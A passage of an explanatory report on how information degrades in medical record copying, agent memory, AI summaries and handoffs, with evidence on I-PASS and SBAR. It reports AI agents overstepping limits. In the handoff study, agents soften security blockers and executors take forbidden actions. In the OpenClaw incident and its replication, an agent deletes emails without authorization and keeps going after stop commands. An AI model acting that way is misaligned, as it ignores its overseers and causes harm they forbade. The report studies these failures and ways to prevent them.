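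Grattan and colleagues also checked the copied text in 173 trainee notes for errors. One reviewer compared it with drug records, scan reports, signed orders and other original evidence, and found 521 errors, about three per note. 86% of the notes had at least one. Of the errors, 61% were omissions, such as a plan that left out an antibiotic the patient was receiving. Another 28% contradicted the evidence, and 11% were out of date.

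The reviewer checked only the copied text, so these figures do not show that it is less accurate than typed text. The reviewer also could not see the rest of the note, so some omissions may have looked worse than they were if the doctor had typed the missing item elsewhere. Out-of-date statements were the only kind of error that became more common as the copied share of a note rose, and they were also the rarest kind, with 58 found.

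### Whether copying harms patients

Tsou and colleagues reviewed 51 publications and called the evidence of direct risk to patients "sparse". They found two studies that related copying to clinical outcomes.

One study covered 212,165 primary care visits at two large medical centers. Researchers identified patients who needed unplanned care within two weeks, and physicians judged whether the first doctor had missed a diagnosis that the available information supported. They found 190 such errors. In 7.4% of these, the doctor had copied earlier notes into the visit note, and copying mistakes contributed to 35.7% of those cases, or about five of the 190 errors (2.6%). The true number may be higher, since the search could find only patients who came back within two weeks. The review found no details of what the copying mistakes were or what happened to the patients.

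The other study concerned advice on diet and exercise for people with diabetes. When doctors recorded the advice in new words each time, patients who were advised more often got their blood sugar under control faster. Copied records of advice showed no such link. This is likely because some of the copied entries described conversations that never took place. If so, the patients lost out because nobody advised them, and the copying only hid the lack of advice.

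The review also describes individual cases that show how copying can contribute to severe harm, though not how often it does. A family doctor failed to diagnose a man's heart disease and copied the same assessment and plan through 12 visits over two years. The man died of a heart attack, and the doctor was found liable. In another case, the first note on a baby recorded no exposure to tuberculosis, although the family had recently been to a country where the disease is common. Clinicians copied that statement for two weeks, until the baby was diagnosed with tuberculous meningitis, which left lasting disabilities.

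Other figures don't directly measure whether copying harms patients. CRICO's *Copy and Paste Risk* reports that malpractice cases involving copied text are about 18% more likely to end in a payment than other cases involving electronic records. All of those patients had already made a claim, so the figure may mean only that a copied note is hard to defend in court. Grattan and colleagues cite a study connecting heavy duplication with hospital-acquired conditions, but all 50 patients in it had such a condition, so it could not show whether copying made one more likely. They also cite evidence that restricting copying reduced readmissions, though they add that bans have not stopped people from copying for long.

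Copying has therefore contributed to harm in individual cases, but the total harm is unknown. The best available count found about five missed diagnoses in more than 200,000 visits. Roughly half the text in many hospital records is duplicated. Most copied text probably does no direct harm, but clinicians still have to read it.

### Wrong answers in an agent's memory

Some AI agents keep a memory of past tasks and look up similar ones before starting a new one. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* that the more closely a new task resembles a stored one, the more closely the agent's answer tends to resemble the stored answer. If the stored answer is wrong, the agent may repeat the mistake and then save it as another example.

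One of their agents wrote code to answer questions about hospital records. It started with 100 correct examples and worked through 2,392 questions, consulting the four most similar examples for each. Another agent predicted the path a self-driving car should take. The researchers compared four rules for what the agents could add to memory.

| What the agent stored | Record questions answered correctly | Driving success |
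|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% |
| Every answer | 13.0% | 32.5% |
| Answers that an AI model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% |
| Answers that passed a check against the answer key | 38.9% | 50.9% |

Storing everything was worse than storing nothing new. The records agent was only 13% accurate, so most of the answers it saved as examples were wrong. A third agent, which identified attacks on computer networks, had the same best and worst storage methods, but its scores ranged only from 60.0% to 63.3%.

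To test whether the wrong answers were responsible, the researchers let the driving agent retrieve the same examples but replaced the stored answers with correct ones. Performance improved immediately. When the agent stored everything, it fell further behind the corrected version as it worked through more tasks, as one would expect if earlier errors were causing new ones.

Deleting bad examples helped only when the judge was reliable. Removing examples that had led to poor results raised the records agent's accuracy from 39% to 43% when the answer key was the judge, but the same rule lowered the driving agent's success from 37% to 34% when an AI model was the judge. Agents doing real work have no answer key, so the best results in the table are closer to an upper limit than to what a user should expect. Most of the experiments also used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024.

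An error can return after someone deletes it. Suppose the agent working on the online shop wrongly concludes that double charges come from customers clicking "pay" twice, and stores this as a rule. In later sessions it investigates clicks and ignores the bank connection, so its logs contain many entries about clicks and none about the bank. If someone deletes the rule and asks the agent to draw lessons from the logs, it may write the same rule again.

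*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) calls this error reproduction. It can also happen in a medical record. The false history of pulmonary embolism had already led a doctor to order a scan. If nobody had spoken to the patient, later readers would have found a test for a suspected clot alongside the history, and might have taken each as support for the other.

Wang and colleagues compared several kinds of agent memory on text versions of household tasks, online shopping and science experiments, using three models. Agents that stored only the rules they had inferred succeeded on 49.0% of new tasks, compared with 53.5% for agents that stored only records of what they had done and how it turned out. The researchers' own design keeps the records, works out advice for each task when needed, and discards the advice afterward. It succeeded on 59.9%.

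That design also chooses among several ways of using its records, which might explain some of its advantage. A narrower comparison changed only whether the agent kept or discarded its advice. Discarding was better in all four tests, by 3 to 28 percentage points, and the weaker model gained most. This supports writing guidance from the records each time, as Liu recommends for summaries. It does not prove that reproduced errors caused the difference, because the evidence for that is a statistical association between older and newer rules, and the stored records still reflect the influence of discarded advice.

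### When AI models read and write the chart

Hospitals are adopting AI tools that listen to a consultation and draft the note, which could make copying less necessary. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* (2026) found less copied-forward text in emergency department notes written with such a tool. The researchers did not check whether those notes were accurate.

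A model that rewrites a note faithfully preserves its errors. In *Efficient Standardization of Clinical Notes using Large Language Models* (2025), researchers had GPT-4 reorganize 1,618 physician notes. They compared 20 of these with the originals in detail and found no loss of clinical content, but warned that models can't verify carried-forward drug lists and histories without enough surrounding information. A stronger model might notice that a history of "PE" conflicts with something else in the chart. If the chart contains no other relevant information, the model would have to ask the patient, as the emergency doctor did.

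Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, tested how repeated text in hospital records affects AI summaries. They had AI models summarize 300 hospital stays from their records. They then padded the records with copied passages, boilerplate or AI-written summaries of earlier notes, so that the added text made up as much as half of the total.

Adding AI-written summaries to the record made the final summaries slightly but consistently worse, while adding copied text and boilerplate made little difference. When added text made up half the record, an AI judge rated accuracy 0.47 points lower on a five-point scale with AI summaries than with copied snippets. That difference is about half the normal variation between two runs of the same model. The harm came from the content of the AI summaries rather than their writing style, since copied notes that a model had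 only reworded did no damage. This fits the general problem with summaries of summaries.

The researchers also tested whether an unsupported diagnosis would spread. They had a model rephrase a passage in each record, then made a second version that differed only in mentioning one extra possible diagnosis, which nothing in the record supported. The main model they tested included that diagnosis in its summary in 24.6% of cases when it was one that often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it was not. Rates for five other models ranged from 2.5% to 31.2%. The summaries nearly always kept the word "possible" or something like it, so the models rarely presented the diagnosis as certain. But the usual scores for summary quality did not detect the added diagnoses.

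A clinician on the team reviewed 24 pairs of summaries and judged that only 14 of the added diagnoses were unsupported. Seven of those 14 reached the summary, and the clinician thought five of the seven would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment. These numbers are small, and the researchers planted the errors in records that predate AI-written notes.

They also tested only one round of summarizing. In a real record the original error stays, so every new summary could repeat it. If each summary independently had a 24.6% chance of repeating the diagnosis, the chance that at least one of five would do so is 1 − 0.754⁵, or about 76%. The true figure is probably lower, because a model that leaves out a particular diagnosis once is likely to leave it out again. But once a summary includes the diagnosis, it appears in two places in the record, which may make later summaries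 more likely to repeat it.

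## How a requirement turns into a suggestion

A handoff can mention a problem but fail to convey what it requires of the next person. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang et al., 2026) describes a company that wants to send a vendor a redacted summary before a deadline. The summary still contains non-public information, so it needs a security review first, and nobody has approved it. One AI agent reviews the request and correctly concludes that the summary has to wait. A second agent writes the handoff and calls the approval "a formality" that can follow later and shouldn't hold up the deadline. The agent that receives the handoff acknowledges that the approval is missing, but asks to send the summary anyway.

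Someone checking this handoff for false statements could easily miss the problem, because the writer mentioned the approval and did not claim that anyone had granted it. But the missing approval was a reason not to send the summary, and the reader no longer treats it as one. The same thing would happen in the online shop if "don't touch the live database" became "avoid the live database where possible".

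### The four parts of a blocker

Sun and colleagues use "blocker" to mean a problem that someone must solve before an action is allowed. They describe each blocker with four fields.

| Field | What the next agent needs to know | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Stop status | Whether the action is forbidden for now | Do not send the summary |
| Prerequisite | What has to happen first | Security approval |
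| Responsible authority | Who can make it happen | The security reviewer |
| Fallback | What the agent may do in the meantime | Request the approval |

The experiment used invented office tasks, such as exporting customer data or changing an audit log, each with a blocker. In all 1,296 episodes, a reviewing agent with the full record correctly identified the blocker, so later mistakes did not come from failing to notice it. The model then wrote a handoff. A separate call to the model, the executor, read the handoff, the goal and a list of possible actions, but not the full policy or the approval status, and chose an action. The researchers tested five models, one of them both with and without extended reasoning, which made six configurations.

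The researchers varied the conditions under which the model wrote the handoff. They counted a blocker as weakened if the model dropped a part the reader needed, or turned the problem into a caveat or something to sort out later.

| Condition | Blockers weakened | Forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Blocker passed on directly | 0% | 0% |
| Approval duty passed to the next agent | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Repeated assurances that the risk is low | 76.4% | 33.3% |
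| Existing plan placed ahead of the blocker | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Similar past case offered as a precedent | 38.3% | 24.2% |
| Repeated compression | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Compression that kept the four fields in view | 27.8% | 0% |

Repeated compression damaged the most blockers but led to about half as many forbidden actions as passing on the approval duty did. This may be because a summary with gaps gives the executor no reason to go ahead, whereas a handoff that passed the duty on could contain an old memory note that looked like permission, along with a vague request that somebody check.

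Sun and colleagues chose conditions that make weakening likely, so their percentages don't show how often it happens in ordinary work. The "repeated compression" took place inside one response, in which the model wrote out a simulated series of stages and then the last summary. The 97.2% therefore doesn't come from a real chain of separate agents like those in which Liu measured the loss of learned rules.

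A separate test, with 48 episodes per condition, included milder summaries. A light summary weakened 25% of the blockers but caused no forbidden actions, so a team that checked only its agents' actions would have missed the problem. A handoff that the researchers called normal, with two simulated stages, weakened every blocker and led to forbidden action in 54.2% of episodes.

Models differed widely. Across all the conditions, including those that passed the blocker on directly, GPT-5.4-mini weakened 22.7% of blockers and never chose a forbidden action. DeepSeek-V4-Pro with extended reasoning weakened 64.8% and chose a forbidden action in 58.3% of episodes. Extended reasoning didn't reliably help. In a smaller set of 68 episodes per configuration, GPT-5.4 took forbidden actions in none of the episodes without extended reasoning and in 17.6% of those with it.

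### Repairing the handoff or checking before acting

The researchers then ran 64 handoffs, nearly all of them damaged, through each of two versions of the executor. Without repair, the executor recognized the blocker in 6.2% of the 128 runs and chose the forbidden action in 85.2%. When the researchers restored all four fields, the recognition rate rose to 99.2% and the forbidden action rate fell to 0.0%.

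The stop status mattered most. When the repair left it out, recognition was only 40.6% and the executor chose the forbidden action in 7.0% of runs. When the repair left out any one of the other fields, the executor never chose it. In a related test with newly written handoffs, adding only the stop status cut the rate of forbidden actions from 81.2% to 0.0%. Adding only the prerequisite cut it to 73.4%, so an executor told that the approval was missing still usually went ahead. But a handoff that adds only the stop status doesn't tell the agent whom to ask or when it may start again.

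Restoring the fallback also replaced the handoff's recommended action, so some executors may have just followed the new recommendation. That can't be the whole explanation, because the repair that omitted the fallback also prevented every forbidden action.

The other approach changed how the executor used the handoff, but not the handoff itself. Prompting the executor to check for visible authorization before acting cut the rate of forbidden action from 85.2% to 1.6%. Stricter versions, such as showing the executor the result of a permission lookup, cut the rate to zero. But 95.3% of the handoffs were still damaged, so another agent reading the same handoff without the prompt would be as likely as before to take a forbidden action.

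An authorization check is easier to add, though, because it needs only an up-to-date list of who may do what. To repair a handoff, someone has to know what is missing from it, and in this experiment the researchers already had the correct blocker to insert.

The forbidden-action rates also depend on how the executor was instructed. Sun and colleagues told it to treat the handoff as authoritative, stop for an explicit blocker, and treat caveats as non-blocking. An executor following these instructions would go ahead once a writer had turned a requirement into a caveat. The 85.2% therefore applies to an executor that trusts the handoff completely, and the authorization prompt shows how much better a slightly less trusting one can do. The instructions cannot explain why the blockers were weakened, because that happened before the executor read anything.

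The tasks were also synthetic, with a short list of possible actions and permissions that never changed. In real work, the approval may arrive while the handoff is being written. An agent that treated every blocker as permanent would score perfectly in this experiment but would get little done in an office, because it would keep waiting after the approval had arrived.

### An instruction lost in compaction

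A requirement can be lost when a summary keeps the task but leaves the requirement out. This apparently happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, whom Fortune (2026) describes as Meta's director of superintelligence alignment and safety research. According to Yue's account, reproduced in Willison (2026), Yue asked OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, to look through an email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until told to. The same request had worked well on a small test inbox. The real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which replaces earlier conversation with a summary, and the agent began deleting emails in bulk.

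In a screenshot, Yue asks the agent at 6:00 pm what it is doing, tells it to stop at 6:01 and 6:02, and types "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, while the agent keeps running commands. Yue couldn't stop it by phone and had to run to the computer. One of the commands spared emails on a "keep list", so the agent still had some details of the job after it had lost the rule about waiting.

Yue's explanation is that compaction lost the instruction. Another user suggested that the agent's standing instructions had told it to be proactive. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue replied that they had deleted every such instruction they could find but might have missed one. Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent kept going after the stop messages, which were new.

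In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the explanation by recreating the situation. They asked an agent running gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to suggest emails to delete but take no action until told. When the history passed 100,000 tokens, software compacted it with the same prompt OpenClaw uses, and a scripted message asked the agent to continue without authorizing any deletions. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but it deleted emails afterward in 30 of them.

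The instruction survived in 25 of the 100 summaries. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the instruction was missing (37%) and in 2 of the 25 where it survived (8%). Repeating the instruction in the first message after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. Some deletions may have remained because a summary can change the task as well as drop the rule. In the example Wang and colleagues print, the request for suggestions became a task of deleting promotional emails and spam.

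They call such a rule a side constraint because it governs how an agent does a task but isn't part of the goal. Compaction prompts focus on the task, so a summary that omits the side constraint still looks complete, and the agent can carry on smoothly.

### How often side constraints survive

To measure the loss more widely, Wang and colleagues wrote 15 constraints, inserted them one at a time into long histories and compacted each history. On average, only 17% of the constraints survived, but that average covers very different methods. Two don't use a language model to write a summary, and one of those keeps only the last five turns, so it was bound to lose an instruction from the beginning. GPT-5.4-mini kept 98% of constraints in its best setting and 6.7% in its worst.

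Many of the histories were also separate conversations joined together, so a rule from the first conversation might reasonably look irrelevant by the twentieth. The researchers therefore collected 126 constraints that people had written in real GitHub issues, which are requests to fix or change software, and compacted the histories of coding agents that had worked on those issues. No method kept more than 28.6% of the constraints.

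Rules about how to reach an answer or action survived least often. Preferences between equally good answers tended to survive more often, but even the best method kept only 36% of them. The length of the history mattered more than the type of rule. On one set of agent histories, the better methods kept about 90% of constraints when the history was 10,000 tokens long, and the share fell as the histories approached 100,000 tokens.

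Users can help a little by stressing that a rule matters. In one comparison, putting "This is an important constraint" in front of the rule raised the share of rules that survived from 24.4% to 38.3%. Telling the summarizing model to look out for constraints also helped, but the model still kept fewer than 40% of them in long chats.

Storing the constraints separately from the summary worked much better. Wang and colleagues had a small model read only the user's messages and copy any constraints into a list, which software then attached to each summary. The list kept 90% to 95% of constraints. They also asked a model to choose between two responses, only one of which obeyed the constraint. It chose correctly 93% to 96% of the time with the list and about 54% without it, which is little better than chance. Reading the user's messages took at most 13 seconds for a history of 100,000 tokens.

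A list like this covers only what the user has said, so it would not include the missing security approval, which an agent discovered during a review. It also needs a way to remove an instruction once the user withdraws it. Otherwise, an agent told to wait for permission may keep waiting after permission arrives.

Decisions made during the work can disappear in the same way. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) describes a coding agent that had chosen an approach that followed the user's request exactly. Compaction removed the decision from its context, and the agent's behavior changed. This is a single case in which another AI agent played the user, but the session was not designed to make compaction fail.

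### What doctors leave out

The closest medical equivalent to "don't act until I tell you to" is probably a patient's code status, the instruction on whether to attempt resuscitation if the heart stops. *Patient handoffs and multi-specialty trainee perspectives across an institution* (Williams, Sebok-Syer and colleagues, 2023) reports a 2014 survey of 687 trainee doctors at Stanford. Only about two-thirds of those who answered the question said that handoffs consistently mentioned code status when a patient was not to receive full resuscitation. One trainee described a handoff that left out code status, which caused confusion when the patient became unstable overnight. Another wanted handoffs to include things *not* to change overnight.

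Doctors also leave out what to do if something goes wrong. *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic* examined 177 simulated handoffs by 30 doctors in Geneva, and 54% contained nothing about possible complications. The doctors passed on only about half of what a panel of three senior doctors considered essential, and more than 60% of what they passed on was not on the panel's list. Doctors with an average of 6.5 more years of experience did no better. The 54% overstates the problem somewhat, because the panel listed no complications to anticipate for three of the eight patients.

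People who know a format may still not use all of it. In *Improving Patient Handoffs and Transitions in Care Among Residents*, Marquez, Gonzalez and colleagues (2024) watched 38 handoffs at a California children's hospital that trains all its residents in I-PASS, a format that includes contingency plans. The most common lapse was still a missing contingency plan, which occurred in 12 of the 38 handoffs.

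A handoff can look thorough without including a plan. *Is Written Sign-Out Sufficient for Attending Hospitalists?* reports on the written handoffs that night doctors consulted when answering 124 questions, mostly from nurses. Of these handoffs, 96% scored 3 or 4 on a quality scale from 0 to 4, which included whether someone had updated the handoff in the past day. Yet 72% had neither a task list nor any guidance on what might happen.

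The harm from such omissions is harder to count. Horwitz, Moin and Krumholz (2008), in *Consequences of inadequate sign-out for patient care*, recorded more than 500 handoffs and traced problems on the next shift back to them. They found omissions that may have contributed to delayed diagnosis and treatment and to near misses. Contemporary OB/GYN reported that some of the most serious problems in the study resulted from missing guidance about likely overnight events. When doctors left out a patient's current condition, the covering doctors found it harder to recognize that the patient was getting worse.

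Handoffs also often leave out pending tests, because the sender has to pass on a duty to check for a result that doesn't exist yet. *Toward Safer Diagnoses*, a review of diagnostic errors, reports that more than 87% of intensive care doctors had faced harmful events linked to poor handoff communication, including missing information about pending results and follow-up. The figure is self-reported and doesn't show how many events involved a pending test.

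### What senders think they have conveyed

Even when a doctor mentions the most important point, the receiver may not realize how important it is. For *Interns overestimate the effectiveness of their hand-off communication* (2010), Chang, Arora and colleagues interviewed first-year pediatric doctors at the University of Chicago after they had handed over 72 patients. The researchers asked the outgoing doctors to predict what the incoming doctors would list as the most important information about each patient, then asked the incoming doctors for their lists.

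For 60% of patients, the sender failed to convey the most important piece of information but believed they had succeeded. The two doctors also disagreed about the reasons behind 60% of the items. Both still rated the handoffs highly. Conditions were better than usual, since the doctors had a room set aside for handoffs and more experienced colleagues supervising them, according to UChicago Medicine's *Communication often fumbled during patient hand-offs in hospital* (2010).

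The incoming doctors had the written handoff with them during the interview and were listing what they considered important, so the 60% does not mean that senders forgot to mention the point. Some doctors had probably heard or read the crucial fact and treated it as background. That would be the same kind of loss as in the vendor example, where the agent knew about the missing approval but gave it no weight.

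Chang and colleagues attribute the senders' overconfidence to a general habit of judging a message by what the speaker knows. A doctor who has spent all night worrying about a child's breathing may mention it briefly and assume that the worry comes across. Nurses interviewed for *Potential uses of AI for perioperative nursing handoffs* described the problem from both sides. When receiving a handoff, they often heard details that seemed irrelevant, and when giving one, they saw little value in some of the receivers' questions.

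Receivers were more likely to take in what the sender asked them to do than what the sender only reported. In Chang's interviews, they took in 69% of items about what might happen and how to respond, 65% of tasks, and only 38% of plain facts. Doctors often leave out contingency plans, even though these are among the items receivers are most likely to take in. Sun and colleagues saw a similar difference in AI agents, which usually ignored the fact that an approval was missing but obeyed an explicit instruction to stop.

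## Fixed formats for handoffs and what they achieve

Doctors leave out contingency plans, and AI agents turn missing approvals into side notes. A form with a named space for each might reduce both problems. Hospitals have invented many such forms. Of the twelve AHRQ chose to review, only I-PASS and SBAR (situation, background, assessment and recommendation) had more than one study of whether they make patients safer.

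### The same patient in I-PASS and SBAR

In the earlier example, the day doctor is handing over a 55-year-old man with chest pain to the night doctor. Jorro-Barón, Suarez-Anzorena and colleagues set a standard for each part of I-PASS in *Implementing a program to improve handoffs and reduce adverse events* so that observers could judge whether doctors had really done it.

| Part | What counts as done | For this patient |
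|---|---|---|
| Illness severity | The sender calls the patient stable, unstable or a "watcher", who may get worse | Watcher |
| Patient summary | At least three of: a summary statement, events before admission, progress in hospital, current assessment, active plans | A week of chest pain, probably unstable angina, heart tests normal so far, on aspirin and metoprolol |
| Action list | A clear list of tasks, or "nothing to do" | Ask about the pain every hour, repeat the heart tests in six hours |
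| Situation awareness and contingency plans | What to do if something goes wrong, or a statement that the sender expects no problems | If the pain gets worse, repeat the tests at once and call the catheter team |
| Synthesis by receiver | The receiver repeats the handoff and needs at most a small correction | The night doctor restates the plan |

The day doctor can't leave the action list or the contingency plans blank, because the night doctor couldn't tell whether there was nothing to do or the day doctor had forgotten to fill them in. If there is nothing to do, the day doctor can say so in a second.

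Suppose the pain returns at 2 a.m. and a nurse phones the night doctor using SBAR. The situation is that the man's chest pain is back and getting worse. The background is suspected unstable angina, with normal test results so far. The nurse's assessment is that his heart may not be getting enough blood, and the recommendation is that the doctor come now and repeat the tests.

SBAR suits this call because the nurse needs one decision. At a shift change, there is often no decision to make yet. The night doctor takes on a patient who may sleep until morning or may get worse, and SBAR has no separate space for what to do in each case. The day doctor can put an if-then plan under "recommendation", but if they forget, the form still looks complete.

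AHRQ rates the evidence that SBAR protects patients as low certainty. In one earlier review, five studies found significantly better patient safety, but a third of the studies found no benefit. Another review, of 28 controlled studies, found large improvements in how closely staff followed SBAR in classrooms, but only small to moderate improvements in clinical work. Ten of those studies also measured what happened to patients, but none of the ten checked whether staff were using SBAR properly. A disappointing result could therefore mean that the format doesn't work or that staff didn't follow it.

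A German trial in seven intensive care wards compared two checklists that doctors used on a tablet during handoffs. In some periods the checklist was an extended SBAR that included read-back, and in others it covered matters such as vaccinations and insurance. The comparison was unusually good because doctors in both periods had a new device and knew that someone was studying their handoffs, so only the content differed. Among 1,038 admissions, deaths, length of stay and returns to intensive care did not differ significantly, but patients in the SBAR periods had better organ-failure scores in their first 24 hours.

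### Before and after I-PASS

I-PASS has much more impressive results. *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014) reports the best-known ones, from 10,740 admissions at nine hospitals that train children's doctors. Medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable adverse events, or harm that better care could have avoided, fell from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100, about one fewer for every 71 admissions. Handoffs took 2.4 minutes per patient before the program and 2.5 minutes after it.

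The study had no control hospitals, so anything else that changed over the same period could have contributed to the drop in preventable harm. Harm that reviewers judged *not* preventable barely changed, from 3.0 to 2.8 events per 100 admissions. If the hospitals had admitted healthier children, or the reviewers had become less diligent, that number should have dropped too. But this result doesn't rule out the effect of other safety work at the time, which would also have reduced preventable harm and left the rest unchanged.

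The benefit was also uneven. AHRQ notes that three of the nine hospitals had no significant reduction in errors, and one of them had more errors than before. Falls, medication errors, procedure-related errors and hospital infections did not change.

It is also hard to tell what produced the benefit, because I-PASS came with a two-hour workshop, role-play, a computer course, feedback from senior doctors who watched handoffs, and a campaign to change the culture. An earlier pilot by the same team suggests that the I-PASS mnemonic may not be the most important part. The pilot used a different, eight-part mnemonic called SIGNOUT? on two wards of one hospital, and errors fell from 33.8 to 18.3 per 100 admissions. This 46% drop was twice the 23% in the nine-hospital study. The pilot also moved handoffs to a quiet, private room and merged the separate handoffs of junior and more senior trainees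 into one. Two wards are limited evidence, but the quiet room is as plausible an explanation for the drop as the mnemonic.

In *Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments*, Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2023) extended the program to 32 hospitals, including 12 community hospitals, and to doctors who treat adults. Outside coaches supported each hospital for 18 months. The share of observed sessions in which doctors usually or always covered all five parts rose from 20% to 66% for spoken handoffs and from 10% to 74% for written ones. Harm from handoffs fell by 47%, from 1.7 to 0.9 major events and from 17.5 to 9.3 minor events per doctor per year.

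The 47% is weaker evidence than the earlier 30% because it comes from a survey, not a search of patients' records. Trainee doctors reported how many of their recent patients had come to harm because of a problematic handoff. They knew their hospital had just spent months improving handoffs, which may have made them less likely to blame one. ACP Hospitalist's *Resident handoff quality, adverse event rate improved after I-PASS implementation* (2022) mentions this lack of blinding as a limitation. The 32 hospitals were also chosen from 80 applicants, partly for their institutional support and the strength of their local teams.

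The survey counted only harm that doctors blamed on handoffs. Harvard Medical School's *Improved hospital handoffs cut adverse events almost half* omits this detail, and its title implies that adverse events in general fell. Several of the researchers, including Starmer and Landrigan, own shares in a company that helps hospitals adopt I-PASS. They designed the study before the company existed, and statisticians with no connection to the company analyzed the data.

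### A randomized trial in Argentina

Jorro-Barón and colleagues tested I-PASS in six children's intensive care units in 2018 and 2019. All six began with their usual handoffs, and the researchers randomly chose when each unit would switch to a Spanish version of the I-PASS program. This design, called a stepped-wedge trial, let them compare units that had switched with units still waiting. The nine-hospital study had no such comparison.

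After the program, the share of spoken handoffs in which the receiver properly summarized what they had heard rose from 1.3% to 87.6%, and the share of written handoffs that included how ill the patient was rose from 0.7% to 94.5%. But the rate of preventable adverse events was 60.4 per 1,000 patient-days both before and after. The doctors did not notice much improvement either, with 41.5% agreeing before the program that important information was often lost during shift changes and 44.8% agreeing afterward.

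I-PASS may still reduce harm by a worthwhile amount. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 26% reduction to a 34% increase, though the 30% reduction from the American study falls just outside it. The researchers chose the trial's size to detect a fall in preventable events from 12% to 4.5%, a drop of nearly two-thirds, so the trial could easily have missed a modest effect.

In the control period in Argentina, infections caught in hospital, medication events and procedure events made up about three-quarters of the events that reviewers sorted by cause. These kinds of harm did not change in the American hospitals. Events related to diagnosis, which a better handoff might plausibly prevent, were only about 3%. So even if I-PASS worked exactly as well in Argentina as in the United States, it would have prevented a smaller share of the harm.

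Accounts of how much time I-PASS takes differ because the trial measured time in two ways. A whole handoff session lasted 35.7 minutes before I-PASS was introduced and 34.7 minutes after, which is no real difference. The time spent on each patient rose 22%, from 5.96 to 7.29 minutes. The sessions also included teaching, and the researchers could not rule out that doctors cut back on other activities to spend longer on each patient. A unit with nothing to cut back should probably plan for an extra minute or so per patient.

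An editorial published with the trial argued that the result should not discourage hospitals. It fairly noted that handoffs are only one of many influences on harm, and that the American team had trained nurses looking for errors as they happened, which few other researchers can afford. It also argued that intensive care units are already so careful that they may catch the consequences of a bad handoff. This may be true, but units with 60 preventable adverse events per 1,000 patient-days still had plenty of harm to prevent.

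The editorial also suggests that units waiting their turn may have started to improve their handoffs early, which would have hidden some of the benefit. This is unlikely, because receivers in the trial gave a proper synthesis in only 1.3% of handoffs before the switch, so the waiting units had clearly not taken up I-PASS. Finally, the editorial argues that randomized trials are a poor way to study complicated social changes. But a before-and-after study of the same change is subject to the same complications and has no comparison group.

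AHRQ found one other randomized trial of I-PASS, in eight intensive care units, and it did not show significantly better patient outcomes either. Doctors there were less likely to feel unprepared for a shift because of a poor handoff, but patients did not leave intensive care sooner or come off ventilators earlier. These outcomes are less sensitive measures than a direct count of errors. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) similarly reports that doctors were still following the format 18 months later, but with no significant change in readmissions or complications.

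The editorial calls the evidence for I-PASS overwhelming, but AHRQ rates its certainty as moderate. The AHRQ reviewers started from low certainty because of the study designs. They raised the rating partly because there are good theoretical reasons to expect a benefit and because similar methods have worked in air travel. They also note that nearly all the evidence for better outcomes comes from I-PASS's developers, and that studies elsewhere with stronger designs more often found no benefit.

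I-PASS gets doctors in many kinds of hospital to pass on more of the information they should, as long as somebody keeps training and watching them. It probably prevents some harm, but a hospital that adopts it should not count on the 30% reduction. A software team that copies only the five headings has even less reason to expect it.

### Twelve facts and six handoffs

Researchers can use AI agents to test the format without the workshops and the quiet room. Zeng did this with short work briefs. A program wrote each brief from twelve made-up facts, such as who owned a software ticket, how many days were left and which change nobody was allowed to reverse. One agent rewrote the brief in a set format, another rewrote that message in the same format, and so on for six handoffs. Each agent saw only the latest message and was told to pass on everything.

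The first of the five formats was ordinary prose. The second, called exact prose here, was prose with an added instruction to include every fact and copy names, numbers and codes exactly. The third was JSON, a common data format, with six fixed headings such as "people", "constraints" and "prohibitions". In the fourth, each fact was a triple of subject, relation and object. In the fifth, each fact had its own line and a label that the agent chose. A strong model answered twelve questions from each message, and a program scored the message by comparing the answers with the original facts.

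When every agent ran on DeepSeek-v4-flash, the format hardly mattered. After six handoffs, at least 97.3% of the facts were intact in every format, and exact prose kept all of them. Most formats lost a little in the first rewrite and then held steady. Ordinary prose continued to decline, but by only 0.4 points over the remaining handoffs.

Exact prose also used fewer tokens than JSON, averaging 143 per message compared with 194. The model did much more hidden reasoning when writing JSON. Including hidden reasoning, a handoff took about 282 tokens in exact prose and 768 in JSON.

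Zeng then repeated the test with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model small enough to run on a home graphics card. This table shows the share of facts that still appeared word for word.

| Format | After 1 handoff | After 6 handoffs | Points lost in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact prose | 94.7% | 81.5% | 13.2 |
| Ordinary prose | 87.3% | 70.7% | 16.6 |
| JSON with fixed headings | 84.2% | 80.0% | 4.2 |
| Triples | 83.0% | 64.5% | 18.5 |
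| Labeled lines | 72.5% | 59.3% | 13.2 |

The weak model had trouble turning prose into a rigid format, and JSON lost almost 16% of the facts at the first step but very little after that. By the sixth handoff, JSON had kept nearly as many facts as exact prose, though it still scored about six points lower on the twelve questions. The experiment stopped there, but if each format had kept losing facts at the same rate, JSON would have overtaken exact prose after nine or ten handoffs.

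Zeng attributes JSON's lower drift to its fixed headings, which let the next agent know where each fact belongs. Structure alone isn't enough, since triples and labeled lines are also structured and drifted about as much as prose. But JSON was the only format with fixed headings, and models see a lot of it in training, so familiarity could explain the result just as well.

The comparison between the two models is also limited because they come from different makers and differ in several other ways besides size. The weak one is far below anything a company would now choose for serious work, so its results are more useful as a warning about placing cheap models in the middle of a chain.

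### When the sender has to choose what to keep

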